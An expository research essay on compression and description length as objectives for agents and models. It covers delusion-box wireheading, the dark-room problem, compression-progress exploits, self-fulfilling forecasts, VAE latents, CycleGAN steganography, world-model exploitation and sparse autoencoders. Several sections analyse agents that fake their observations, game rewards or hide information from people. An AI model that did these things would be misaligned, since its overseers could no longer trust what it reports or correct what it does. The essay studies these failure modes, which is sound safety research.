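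A commenter called localdeity doubted that optimising has much to do with compressing. If someone is content with three-quarters of 2^100 possible worlds, satisfying her shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58. Localdeity also argued that ten heavy rocks take as many bits to describe in the top row of a rack as in the bottom row, but more work to put there. Wentworth replied that such a large target ought to be easy to hit, and that the energy spent on lifting rocks could have shortened descriptions elsewhere. The second reply works only if the code also describes the rest of the world.

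### An agent that can rewrite its own observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies idealised agents that can control what they see. These agents, which can't run on any real computer, consider every program that could be producing their observations and weight the programs by a prior, such as the Solomonoff prior.

A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs that program on whatever the world outputs, and the agent sees only the result. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. In the vault, this setup would be like letting the guard put any picture in front of the camera.

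A prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It could study the vault until it can forecast the footage, or it could program the delusion box to show a blank screen. Learning about the box is usually much quicker. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining prior weight, so an agent makes roughly −log₂(w) mistakes before it learns a fact with prior weight w. Suppose worlds with a delusion box have a thousandth of the weight, while the true world has 2^(−1,000). The agent will learn that it has a box after about 10 mistakes, but could make about 1,000 before it learns everything about its world. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent believes it has the box, it will immediately program a predictable sequence, since real footage could only cause more mistakes.

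A knowledge-seeking agent scores higher the more possible worlds its observations rule out. Every world with a delusion box could show a blank screen, so watching a blank screen can never reduce the total weight of the remaining worlds below a thousandth, while watching the vault can reduce it towards 2^(−1,000). The agent therefore has a reason to leave the box alone, or at least not to use it all the time.

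Ring and Orseau call these claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", not full proofs. The argument about knowledge-seeking applies to an agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way. Orseau (2011) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that a knowledge-seeking agent explores optimally in the long run, for certain ways of weighting the future.

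However, a knowledge-seeking agent could spend its time ruling out possible worlds by watching white noise, without learning anything about the vault or diamonds. Each world in this setting is a deterministic program, so every bit of noise rules out about half of the remaining weight.

Agents that pursue rewards or goals also use the box. The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward signal and still see everything else, but the prediction-seeking agent has to blind itself, which is dangerous if the world can alter its code. Ring and Orseau think that in that case the prediction-seeking agent would resemble an agent whose only task is to survive, though it would still have to give up some information about the world to keep its predictions correct.

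*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent would use its observations to infer whether the diamond is in the vault, so faking the footage would gain it nothing. This requires an accurate model, but an agent with an inaccurate one has more basic problems than delusion boxes. For example, it may shoot itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

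The designers would also need to know which variable in the model stands for the diamond. Suppose the model stores (D xor L, L), and they take the first bit to mean "diamond present". The agent can then get a full score in an empty vault by turning on the lamp, even though its model is perfectly accurate.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, animals act to keep their surprise low, where surprise is the code length, under the animal's internal model, of what it senses. Critics ask why animals don't just find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

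Friston and other defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. A creature that evolved to expect food and company would find it very surprising to starve alone in the dark. Suppose it expects to be full 90% of the time. Each hungry hour in the dark room then carries 3.32 bits of surprise. If foraging keeps it full 80% of the time, the average falls to 0.79 bits an hour, so it should leave the room.

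The reply works as long as the expectation stays fixed. If the creature updated its expectations by the rule that predicted the coin flips in the first section, 1,000 hungry hours would take about 10 bits to encode in total. Foraging for 1,000 hours would take about 727 bits, so starving would give the shorter description. Evolution might well keep an animal's expectations fixed, but then they serve the same purpose as Wentworth's Q. One commenter on his post noted that Friston often builds them the same way, by writing down a utility function and taking its exponential.

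Friston's later formulations also reward an action for the information it is expected to bring. A dark room scores poorly on this measure too, because the agent soon has nothing left to learn there. The agent's behavior then depends on how much weight this information gets relative to its preferences. Leon Lang, who reviewed Wentworth's post, suggested that people might first predict a desirable world and then make the prediction come true, but he wasn't sure he believed it.

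### Surprise minimisation in practice

In *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents that minimise surprise without any built-in preferences. Training alternates between fitting a model of how likely different observations are and improving the agent's behaviour so that it meets more of the likely ones. This is the refitted code from the table of plans, so we might expect the agents to look for a dark room.

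Instead, the agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and escape enemies in a maze, all without a reward for any particular task. Adding SMiRL to an ordinary task reward helped agents learn the task faster.

Berseth and colleagues designed the method for unstable environments, where an agent that does nothing will be attacked or pushed over and its observations will keep changing. Staying upright is more predictable than falling, which can happen in many ways. In a quiet environment, the same objective gives the agent no reason to act, because its observations are already easy to predict.

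The agent's behaviour also depends on which actions are available. Suppose an unguarded vault has a 5% chance of changing each minute, and guarding it lowers this to 1%. If the agent codes each minute separately, guarding shortens its record from 0.29 bits a minute to 0.08. But turning its camera to the wall would shorten the record to almost nothing, so the agent guards the vault only if it can't do that. Likewise, if losing a game froze the screen and the agent kept scoring points for predicting it, losing quickly could be the best strategy. The successes of SMiRL are good evidence that surprise minimisation can produce competent behaviour in a hostile environment, but weaker evidence about agents that can choose their environment or interfere with their sensors.

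One way to limit the danger is to make low surprise a small part of the reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control (2021)* applies this idea to a simulation in which an agent sets energy prices to influence how people use power. The agent's reward was its usual energy reward plus α times the SMiRL reward, and an α of around 0.12 worked best. With the SMiRL reward, the learning algorithm kept energy use steadier throughout training and settled on a more stable final policy than it did without it. Steady demand is useful to a power grid, so predictability was part of what the designers wanted here. With a much larger α, the agent could sacrifice the energy reward for steadiness.

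### Rewarding progress instead of predictability

Jürgen Schmidhuber addresses the dark room problem by rewarding improvement in compression. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), an agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps trying to compress it. Whenever it finds a shorter encoding, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved.

Learning the bias of the coin that landed heads 800 times in 1,000 flips would give the agent a one-time reward of about 273 bits. A dark room gives almost no reward, because the agent learns to predict it right away. A screen of white noise gives none, because it can't be compressed. Schmidhuber calls both boring. The agent should therefore look for patterns it hasn't learned yet but could learn, and he thinks this drive explains much of science, art and humour. He assumes that a better explanation of the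 past can only help an agent in future, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might be harmful.

He presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, objected during the questions afterwards. Yudkowsky said the reward would be highest for an agent that builds a device to encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key. He recounts the exchange in *Unforeseen maximum* and in a later talk at Stanford, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*.

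Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a random 256-bit key. To an agent that can't break the cipher, the result looks like noise and takes a million bits to store. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the whole record with the key, a short program for the cipher and the instruction "a million 1s". This saves nearly a million bits, thousands of times what the agent earned from the coin. The device can then pick a new key and start again, so the agent can keep earning this reward for as long as the device runs, whereas discovering a law of physics is rewarded only once.

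In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks discusses a similar case from Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator turns a hidden seed of n bits into a sequence of 2^n bits, and the agent then looks up the seed. With a 40-bit seed, this could shorten the agent's description of the sequence by about a trillion bits. Looks points out that the saving depends on whether computing time counts as part of the description. If time doesn't count, the agent could have compressed the sequence from the start by storing only the first few bits and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces them. Learning the true seed would then save nothing. If time counts only logarithmically, as in the speed prior, learning the seed saves at most about log n bits, or roughly 5 for a 40-bit seed.

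The same reasoning applies to encryption, so neither trick would work on an agent with unlimited computing power. But Schmidhuber proposed the reward for agents with limited computing power, and the tricks do work on those. As a fix, Looks suggests weighting compression progress by how important the data are, so that books and faces count but pseudorandom sequences don't. He admits this is less elegant. It also means the designers have to decide what matters, as they did when they chose Q.

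Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, address a different weakness. An agent can't measure its progress on some data until it has learned from them, so they propose that it predict the progress instead. They prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time the agent has spent computing without a breakthrough, and they find the same trend in experiments with three simple but universal computing systems.

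They also distinguish several ways in which a new observation can relate to what an agent already knows. It may be noise, or it may contain a pattern of its own. They consider an observation most interesting when it reveals a shorter description of earlier data, or when earlier data help to describe it. A newly revealed key fits this description if the agent's computing time is limited. An agent that judged sources by their recent breakthroughs might also find the encrypting device especially promising, since each key the device revealed would be a new breakthrough.

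Some researchers have used language models to judge what people would find interesting, and this test would probably exclude the device. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because people and AI systems may be able to learn from different things. They want the system to be able to make discoveries in areas that human intuition hasn't explored. That is a reasonable aim for a self-improving system, but it gives up the weighting that Looks wanted as a safeguard.

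### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can change what it describes through its predictions alone, if people act on them. Suppose a system forecasts the chance that a bank will fail, and depositors withdraw their money when the forecast is high. Several forecasts, say 10%, 40% and 99%, might each be accurate once people had read them. Their average log losses would be 0.47, 0.97 and 0.08 bits. A system that picked the forecast with the lowest loss would therefore choose 99% and cause a bank run. The forecast would be perfectly calibrated, because banks with this forecast would fail 99% of the time.

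Training may also reward the system for being inaccurate. Suppose that if it states a probability q for some event, the real chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5q. The only accurate forecast is 60%. But under log loss, the forecast with the lowest average loss is about 82%, which raises the real chance to only 71%. The average loss falls from 0.97 bits to 0.92 because the event becomes more likely, and a confident forecast has a low loss when the event happens.

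Log loss is an example of a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the best average score by stating the true probability. We can work out what happens to any smooth rule of this kind when the forecaster does have influence. Let G(q) be the average score for an accurate forecast of q. If the true probability is p, the average score for stating q is

G(q) + (p − q)G′(q).

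Now let p depend on the forecast, and write it p(q). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

q − p(q) = p′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if G′(q) is zero, which means that the forecaster scores the same whether or not the event happens. When a forecast is close to accurate, exaggerating it slightly barely reduces its accuracy but makes the higher-scoring outcome more likely.

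The size of the error depends on the rule. In the example where the accurate forecast is 60%, the results are as follows.

| Scoring rule | Best forecast | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 82% | 71% |
| Squared error | 100% | 80% |
| Rule with G(q) = e^(50q) | 62% | 61% |

The exponential rule has a small error because G′/G″ is only 1/50, which makes the error a fiftieth of p′(q). For a yes-or-no event, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome can make the error as small as she likes by replacing 50 with a larger number.

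However, this doesn't help with the bank. The exponential rule gives higher scores to accurate forecasts of high probabilities, so the system would still choose 99%. Changing the exponent to −50q would generally favour the low forecast instead, which the designer presumably prefers. But she has to know in advance which outcome she wants and build it into the rule, so the rule no longer measures only accuracy.

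These incentives affect a system that takes its own influence into account. Ordinary training on past records doesn't directly reward influence, because the outcomes were settled before the system made its forecasts. Repeated retraining can still lead to a self-fulfilling forecast by accident. In the 60% example, if the system first forecasts 40%, the event will happen 50% of the time. If it then forecasts 50%, the event will happen 55% of the time, and further retraining will move the forecast towards 60%. In the bank example, the starting forecast can decide the result. If any forecast above 40% produces a failure rate higher than the forecast, a system that starts at 50% will drift up to 99%, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for causing bank runs.

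A designer can avoid both problems by asking for the chance that the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast, and scoring the system only in cases where nobody did. Bengio and colleagues had this sort of counterfactual question in mind for their Scientist AI. The system then gains nothing by influencing depositors. But the answer is about a world in which nobody reads it, so it may be wrong once somebody does.

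## Experiments on the codes that generative models and world models learn

The vaults were imagined, but we can also count bits in trained networks and check which part of a description carries the information. Many experiments that do this use the variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of network in which Locatello and colleagues looked for separate variables for position and colour.

Suppose Alice uses a VAE to send Bob a frame from the vault camera. Her encoder turns the frame x into a latent code z, a short list of numbers, and she sends z using a prior distribution that she and Bob agreed on beforehand. They both have the same decoder, which turns z into a probability for every possible frame, so Alice can use those probabilities to encode the actual frame. This second part of the message corrects whatever z got wrong or left out.

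The encoder gives a distribution over suitable codes, not a single z, and Alice can use this freedom. If four codes would do equally well, she can let the next two bits of some other message decide which one to send. After decoding the frame, Bob runs the encoder on it, works out which of the four she chose, and recovers the two bits. Yang and colleagues explain that with this trick, known as bits-back coding, the net length of the message is on average exactly what a VAE minimises:

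R + D, where R = average of log e(z|x) − log m(z), and D = average of −log d(x|z).

Here e is the encoder, m the prior and d the decoder. The rate R is the net number of bits in the latent, and the distortion D is the number of bits in the correction. Alice gets no bits back for the first frame if she has no other message to send, but in a long series the frames she has already encoded can serve as that message. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) made the scheme practical, so the VAE's objective corresponds to the length of a real message. That length doesn't include the description of the networks themselves.

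### Equal totals with full or empty latents

If a frame contains H bits of information on average, R + D can't be less than H, but a perfect VAE could reach H in many ways. Suppose H is 10 bits, one of which records whether the diamond is present. The latent could hold all 10 bits and leave nothing to correct, or it could hold only the diamond bit and leave 9 bits to correct. It could also hold nothing, if the decoder can encode the whole frame in 10 bits by predicting each pixel from the ones before it.

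Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that the rate and the distortion limit how much the latent can tell us about the image. If I is that amount of information, then

H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

In a perfect VAE the two limits meet, and the mutual information I can take any value from 0 to H without changing the total. Training on the total therefore doesn't favor a model that puts all the information in the latent over one that puts none there, or the reverse.

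They demonstrated this on an artificial dataset with one hidden variable, which took one value 70% of the time and the other 30%. Each noisy observation carried 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits) of information about the hidden variable. A model trained to minimise R + D reproduced the distribution of the data, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats, and its latent mixed the two values. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5 nats. It reproduced the data just as well, and its latent formed two clusters that closely matched the two values. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

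For a more realistic test, Alemi and colleagues trained 12 VAE architectures on MNIST's handwritten digits, in 209 runs. They minimised D + βR, which is the code length when β is 1. A smaller β reduces the penalty on latent bits. The runs described next all used one architecture with a powerful decoder.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Total (nats) | What reconstructions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
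| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing: an 8 came back as a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Which digit it was, and the width of its strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

The first two totals differ by only 0.3 nats, less than half a bit, although one latent carries no information about the image and the other identifies the digit. The smallest total in all 209 runs was 80.2 nats, with a rate of 0. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, 14 models had totals within about 0.8 nats of the best, with rates from 0.0074 to 10.92.

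Different rates give exactly the same total description length only if the networks have unlimited capacity. The trained models with high rates had much longer total descriptions, so in practice the architecture largely determines which rate gives the shortest one. When Alemi and colleagues trained on the true code length, at most one of the 12 architectures kept the digit's identity in the code and left its finer details to the decoder.

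Alemi and colleagues recommend lowering β or choosing a target rate. Both methods fill the latent, but they no longer aim for the shortest description. At a β of 0.1, the description was twice as long as the best one. A target rate also sets how many bits the latent holds, but not which ones. In the ideal case, any one bit about the vault frame saves exactly one bit of correction, so the latent could meet a one-bit target by encoding the diamond, the lamp or D xor L. The artificial dataset avoided this problem because it had only one hidden variable.

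### Why latents go unused

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) had already found empty latents in models of text. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, they wanted a latent that would capture the topic and style of a whole sentence. Their decoder was a recurrent network that predicts each word from the ones before it. With the plain method, the encoder almost always gave the same distribution of codes for every sentence, so the rate was zero. This later became known as posterior collapse, the term used in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023).

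Bowman and colleagues blamed the training process. At first the latent is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the preceding words. Once the decoder ignores the latent, the encoder gets almost no signal about what would be useful to encode. To fix this, they tried gradually raising the weight on the rate term from zero to its full value, and they also tried hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder during training.

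They tested these remedies on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and compared the results with those of an ordinary language model with no latent. The lengths below are in nats per sentence.

| What the decoder can see | Model without a latent | VAE: latent + correction |
|---|---|---|
| All preceding words | 100 | 2 + 99 = 101 |
| No preceding words | 135 | 15 + 110 = 125 |

With the full decoder, putting two nats in the latent reduced the correction by only one nat. This comparison slightly disadvantages the VAE, because its figures are upper bounds. With the weakened decoder, 15 nats in the latent reduced the correction by 25. The latent shortened the total code only when the decoder couldn't get the same information using fewer nats.

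Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that better training wouldn't solve the problem, because ignoring the latent can be the best solution. Bits-back coding is fully efficient only if the encoder's distribution over codes, q(z|x), equals the exact distribution that the decoder and prior imply, p(z|x). The expected length is at least

H + average KL divergence of q(z|x) from p(z|x).

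A practical encoder only approximates the exact posterior p(z|x), so a latent that carries information normally makes the code longer. If H is 100 nats and the mismatch is 2, using the latent takes at least 102 nats. A sufficiently powerful decoder can reach 100 by leaving the latent empty, because p(z|x) is then the prior, which the encoder can match perfectly. The two codes would tie if the encoder were always exact, but in practice the empty latent has a small advantage.

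Chen and colleagues use this preference to control roughly what the latent holds by limiting the decoder. If the decoder has access to only a small window around each pixel, it can predict texture without the latent, but information about an object's overall shape has to go through the latent. The resulting models also compressed well, setting records on MNIST and Omniglot at the time.

*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes a different arrangement that allows an arbitrarily powerful decoder. The VAE has to encode an auxiliary representation of the image whether or not the decoder uses it. The message therefore already contains those bits when the decoder starts on the full image, and using them can only shorten the rest. In theory, the shortest description always uses the latent.

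These experiments are old and used small networks. Later work mostly changed what researchers can do about empty latents, and the problem of what the latents mean remains. Equally good training runs can produce latents with completely different structures, which *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) still lists as a recurring difficulty.

### Detail hidden in a readable map

An empty latent is easy to detect because its rate is zero. A code that people think they can read may be more misleading, because its information may not be where they look. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports an example in a system that converts aerial photographs into street maps and back.

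CycleGAN trains one network to turn photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Two discriminator networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes the output to look realistic. The objective also requires a photograph turned into a map and back to match the original. The designers hoped the map would preserve the photograph's content in its streets and buildings.

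The reconstructions included details that seemed to be missing from the generated maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, but the second network restored the dots perfectly. After increasing the contrast, Chu and colleagues found faint, fine-grained variation in parts of the map that had looked blank.

Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the maps, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as an ordinary JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. But smooth noise, which varies gradually across the image, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the map's fine variation rather than in what a person would see.

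A map has plenty of room for such a signal. A map of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 196,608 values. Each value could carry one bit, depending on whether it is raised by one level or left alone, for a total of about 24 kilobytes.

Chu and colleagues also found that they could add a faint pattern to almost any map and make the second network produce whatever photograph they chose. As training went on, weaker patterns were enough, which suggests that the second network was learning to respond to hidden signals. ARC feared that reporters might send hidden messages through their choice of words, and this is an example of similar hidden communication in trained networks.

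*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and describes the network's job as compressing the photograph into the map. That is a fair description of what happens to the information, but the objective rewards realistic images and accurate reconstruction, not a short code. It doesn't penalize the hidden signal unless the discriminator detects it. If training instead penalized each map's length in a code fitted to real maps, the faint noise would add a large penalty, because real maps don't contain it. But one map can correspond to a huge number of photographs with different roofs and trees, so without the noise the reconstructions would have to get worse.

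Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, separate from its visible colours, where the network could store the extra detail openly. They also thought a network that couldn't hide information might learn more meaningful correspondences, but they left both ideas for later work.

### Acting on a compressed view of a game

Another part of the same system can also read the latent code. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained agents that see a video game only through a compressed code. A VAE reduces each frame to 32 numbers, and a recurrent network predicts the next 32 from the current ones and the agent's action. A controller chooses actions using only the code and the recurrent network's internal state. The VAE and recurrent network, which together model the game, have about 4.3 million and 420,000 parameters respectively, while the controller has 867.

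For a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the VAE and the recurrent network on 10,000 games played with random actions. Neither network received any information about the score, so their training gave no special weight to the parts of the picture that matter for driving. A controller that saw only the VAE's 32-number code averaged 632 points, wobbling and missing sharp corners. A controller that also used the recurrent network's state averaged 906, above both the 900 required to solve the game and the previous best of 838. The code lost some visual detail but kept enough information about the track for the controller to drive.

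In a second experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters threw from the other side of a room. This time it practised entirely inside the learned simulator. It scored a point for every step it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 in the real game counted as success.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the same work, reports that the simulator couldn't keep track of the exact number of monsters. A controller trained in the simulator can benefit from errors like this. If certain movements made the simulated monsters disappear, the controller would learn to make them, even if those movements had no such effect in the real game.

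Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the simulator's temperature, a setting that makes its predictions more random. This makes the simulated game harder than the real one and the simulator's mistakes harder to exploit reliably. Agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) extends the idea by training the controller in many randomised variants of the simulator, so a strategy that depends on an error in one variant is less likely to work in the others.

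The bad strategies in these experiments arose because compression left the world model with errors and the controller's training then rewarded any strategy that exploited them. A world model can therefore predict most frames well and still be a poor environment for training an agent, because the agent can learn to visit the situations where the predictions are wrong.

### When a small object isn't worth its bits

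The controller receives the latent but not the correction, so the agent loses any information the VAE leaves to the correction. We can calculate when this would happen to a small diamond. Suppose a frame has 10,000 pixels and the decoder treats the error in each pixel as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An error of size e in a pixel then adds e²/(2σ²) nats to the description length.

Suppose the diamond covers 4 pixels, each wrong by 1 if the latent omits the diamond. Stating its position takes log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. Suppose also that a faint shadow covers 5,000 pixels, each wrong by 0.1 if the latent omits the shadow, and that specifying one of 50 shadow levels takes 3.9 nats.

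| | Nats to state it | Nats saved if σ = 1 | Nats saved if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the diamond | 9.2 | 2 | 200 |
| Strength of the shadow | 3.9 | 25 | 2,500 |

When σ is 1, the shortest description includes the shadow and omits the diamond, even though the diamond is ten times as bright against its background and is the only thing the designer cares about. When σ is 0.1, the description includes both. Whether the diamond is included depends on the noise level, which the designer may have chosen without considering this effect.

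The fireball experiment shows a model failing to track objects that matter, but not that this calculation explains the failure. The simulator could have gotten the number of monsters wrong because the VAE dropped a distant one, or because the recurrent network predicted its movement badly. An objective that also trained the latent to predict reward would give the monsters more weight, though the code might be less useful for a different task.

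Training on reconstruction can also preserve too much. Quellec notes that a strong demand for accurate observations keeps fine detail at the expense of abstraction, while relaxing it risks losing information useful for prediction. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), vision researchers may judge a world model by how realistic its frames look, while those who train agents look at whether it improves performance on a task. The survey favours judging world models by the decisions they support, and by that standard a realistic reconstruction of the vault that left out the diamond would fail.

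### Predicting the code instead of the picture

One way to stop a model from spending its capacity on shadows is not to make it reconstruct pixels. A joint-embedding predictive model encodes the current frame as z_t and the next frame as z_{t+1}, then predicts the second code from the first. Quellec writes this kind of objective as the average of

‖f(z_t) − z_{t+1}‖²,

where f is the predictor. He treats it as only one of several requirements for a good latent. By itself, it has a useless perfect solution. The encoder can output the same code for every frame, and the predictor can output that code too. The error is then exactly zero, whatever happens in the vault. This is the dark room again, except that the model switches off its own view instead of changing the world.

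Suppose we write the diamond as D = 1 or −1 and the lamp as L = 1 or −1. As before, the diamond has a 1% chance of changing each minute, while someone sets the lamp at random. Let the code be a single number, z = aD + bL. The best forecast of D has an average squared error of about 0.04, and the best forecast of L has an error of 1. The total error is therefore about

0.04a² + b²,

which is smallest when a and b are both zero. Any information at all makes the score worse, because nothing in the vault is perfectly predictable.

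A joint-embedding model can collapse to a constant code without any part of the system having to model the frames. A lossless description prevents this because Bob has to be able to rebuild the frame. Every bit the latent leaves out has to go in the correction, so the total can't fall below H. The latent may still be empty, as in Bowman and colleagues' early runs, but then the decoder has to model what frames look like.

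The remedies give the constant code a bad score or make it hard for training to reach. In a contrastive method, for example, the model has to pick the true next frame from several candidates by comparing their codes. If there are eight candidates and all have the same code, the model can only guess, and its log loss is 3 bits. Other methods take the target code from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and don't adjust that copy to make the prediction easier. The constant code would still score perfectly under these methods, but in practice training often doesn't reach it.

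A third approach requires the codes to vary. In the vault example, if the code must have a variance of 1, then a² + b² = 1, and the smallest error comes from a = 1 and b = 0. The code then encodes the diamond and not the lamp, as the designer wanted. LeJEPA (2025) and LeWorldModel (2026), a world model trained from pixels, strengthen this requirement by pushing the codes towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

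This rules out the constant code but doesn't guarantee the intended one. Suppose the camera also shows a warning light that switches between on and off every minute. The light varies as much as the diamond and is perfectly predictable, so a one-number code should store the light and drop the diamond. A longer code could store both. But if the predictor is flexible enough, rotating a Gaussian code would mix its variables without changing the score, as in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result.

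Quellec also points out that predictive methods may discard whatever doesn't help predict the future. This is useful when the random lamp is a distraction, but not when the designer needs to know about it. A thief who arrives at an unpredictable moment could be as hard to forecast as the lamp.

### Skills found by compression

*Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) successfully used compression to divide recordings of behaviour into reusable skills, such as walking to an object and picking it up. Reproducing the recorded actions isn't enough to identify these skills, because a single skill for the whole recording or a separate skill for every step could also reproduce the actions.

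Their method, called LOVE, minimises the number of bits needed to name the sequence of skills, as long as the skills still reproduce the actions well enough. The length is

average number of skills per recording × average bits per skill.

Suppose an agent collects three of ten types of object, with no repeats, in a 24-step recording. If each step is one of five equally likely actions, naming every step takes about 56 bits. Describing the same recording as three skills of the form "go to this object and pick it up" takes about 10 bits.

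This measure doesn't count the length of the skills themselves. In the example, if each of the 720 possible orders had its own skill, naming one would take only 9.5 bits, slightly fewer than naming the three intended skills. A full two-part code would also count the bits needed to store 720 behaviours instead of ten. LOVE restricts the total number of skills and relies on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they minimise the length of the message but not that of the model, which they leave for future work.

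They first tested the method on sequences of coloured frames. Each sequence contained six patterns, and each pattern was three yellow, three blue or three green frames. The best possible code for the order of the patterns took 6.32 nats. LOVE's code averaged 6.34 nats, and 99% of the boundaries it marked were real. An earlier method, trained only to fit the frames, fit them about equally well, but its code averaged 7.58 nats and only 87% of its boundaries were real. In a few runs, LOVE's code took less than 6.32 nats because it left out information needed to reconstruct the frames perfectly, as with the small diamond.

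The main test used 2,000 recordings of an agent collecting three objects in a 10-by-10 grid. Each skill LOVE learned consisted of moving to an object and picking it up. Of the boundaries LOVE marked, 90% were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. The two earlier methods mostly learned skills that lasted a single action. They found nearly every real boundary, but only 19% of the boundaries they marked were real. Forcing their skills to last at least three steps raised this to at most 27%.

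LOVE also needed the three-step minimum during training because it tended to get stuck on single-action skills, even though their long code gives them a poor score under the objective. As in the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, a short description existed, but ordinary optimisation had trouble finding it.

Jiang and colleagues then gave new agents the learned skills and asked them to collect five objects in order, two more than in any recording. When the only reward came at the end, only the agents with LOVE's skills succeeded, and the rest scored zero. With a reward for each object, one of the earlier methods eventually solved the task but took more than eight times as many steps as LOVE. LOVE also did best in a three-dimensional version with camera images, where the recordings showed two objects and the new task required four.

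The recordings suited this method unusually well. A search program had produced the main set by finding efficient routes, so "go to an object and pick it up" was the repeated unit in the data. Jiang and colleagues warn that recordings often contain noisy or unhelpful behaviour, and that the method might then learn skills that reproduce it.

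## Experiments on explanations chosen for brevity

Designers can also apply description length to an already trained network to find out which concepts it uses. The vault's predictor turns each frame into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the diamond may not correspond to any single number. A network can represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts come up at once.

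A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list of latents, almost all of which are zero for any given input. Its decoder has one direction for each latent, and these directions together form a dictionary. The decoder approximates the original activations by scaling each active latent's direction by the latent's strength and adding the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and either penalises the total strength of the latents or limits how many can be active. People then work out what a latent means by looking at the inputs that activate it.

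### Choosing a dictionary by its length

Researchers want latents that people can understand, but no training objective measures that directly, so they reward sparsity, meaning few active latents per input. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that description length is a better guide. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. She sends the decoder once, then lists the active latents for each token. With k active latents, D directions in the dictionary and B bits for each latent's strength, a token takes at most about

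k(B + log₂ D) bits.

A larger dictionary can usually reach the same accuracy with fewer active latents, but each active latent takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a published SAE with two extremes, using 7 bits to encode the strength of each active latent.

| Description of GPT-2's activations | Active latents | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations, sent directly | none | 5,376 |
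| Published SAE with 25,000 directions | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the one-entry-per-text dictionary, but that figure comes from multiplying the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits needed to name an entry, instead of adding them as the formula requires. After correction, the published SAE still gives the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. It is also the only lossy description of the three, since it captures 93% of the variance in the activations.

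These figures leave out the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the published SAE's dictionary takes about 134 million bits. Using the SAE instead of sending the activations directly saves that many bits within about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would need about 10^602 entries, so counting the dictionary's bits, as a full two-part code does, rules it out.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of many sizes on MNIST's handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest dictionaries learned shapes close to whole digits, much like memorised examples, while the densest learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could belong to several digits, which is probably what a person would have chosen.

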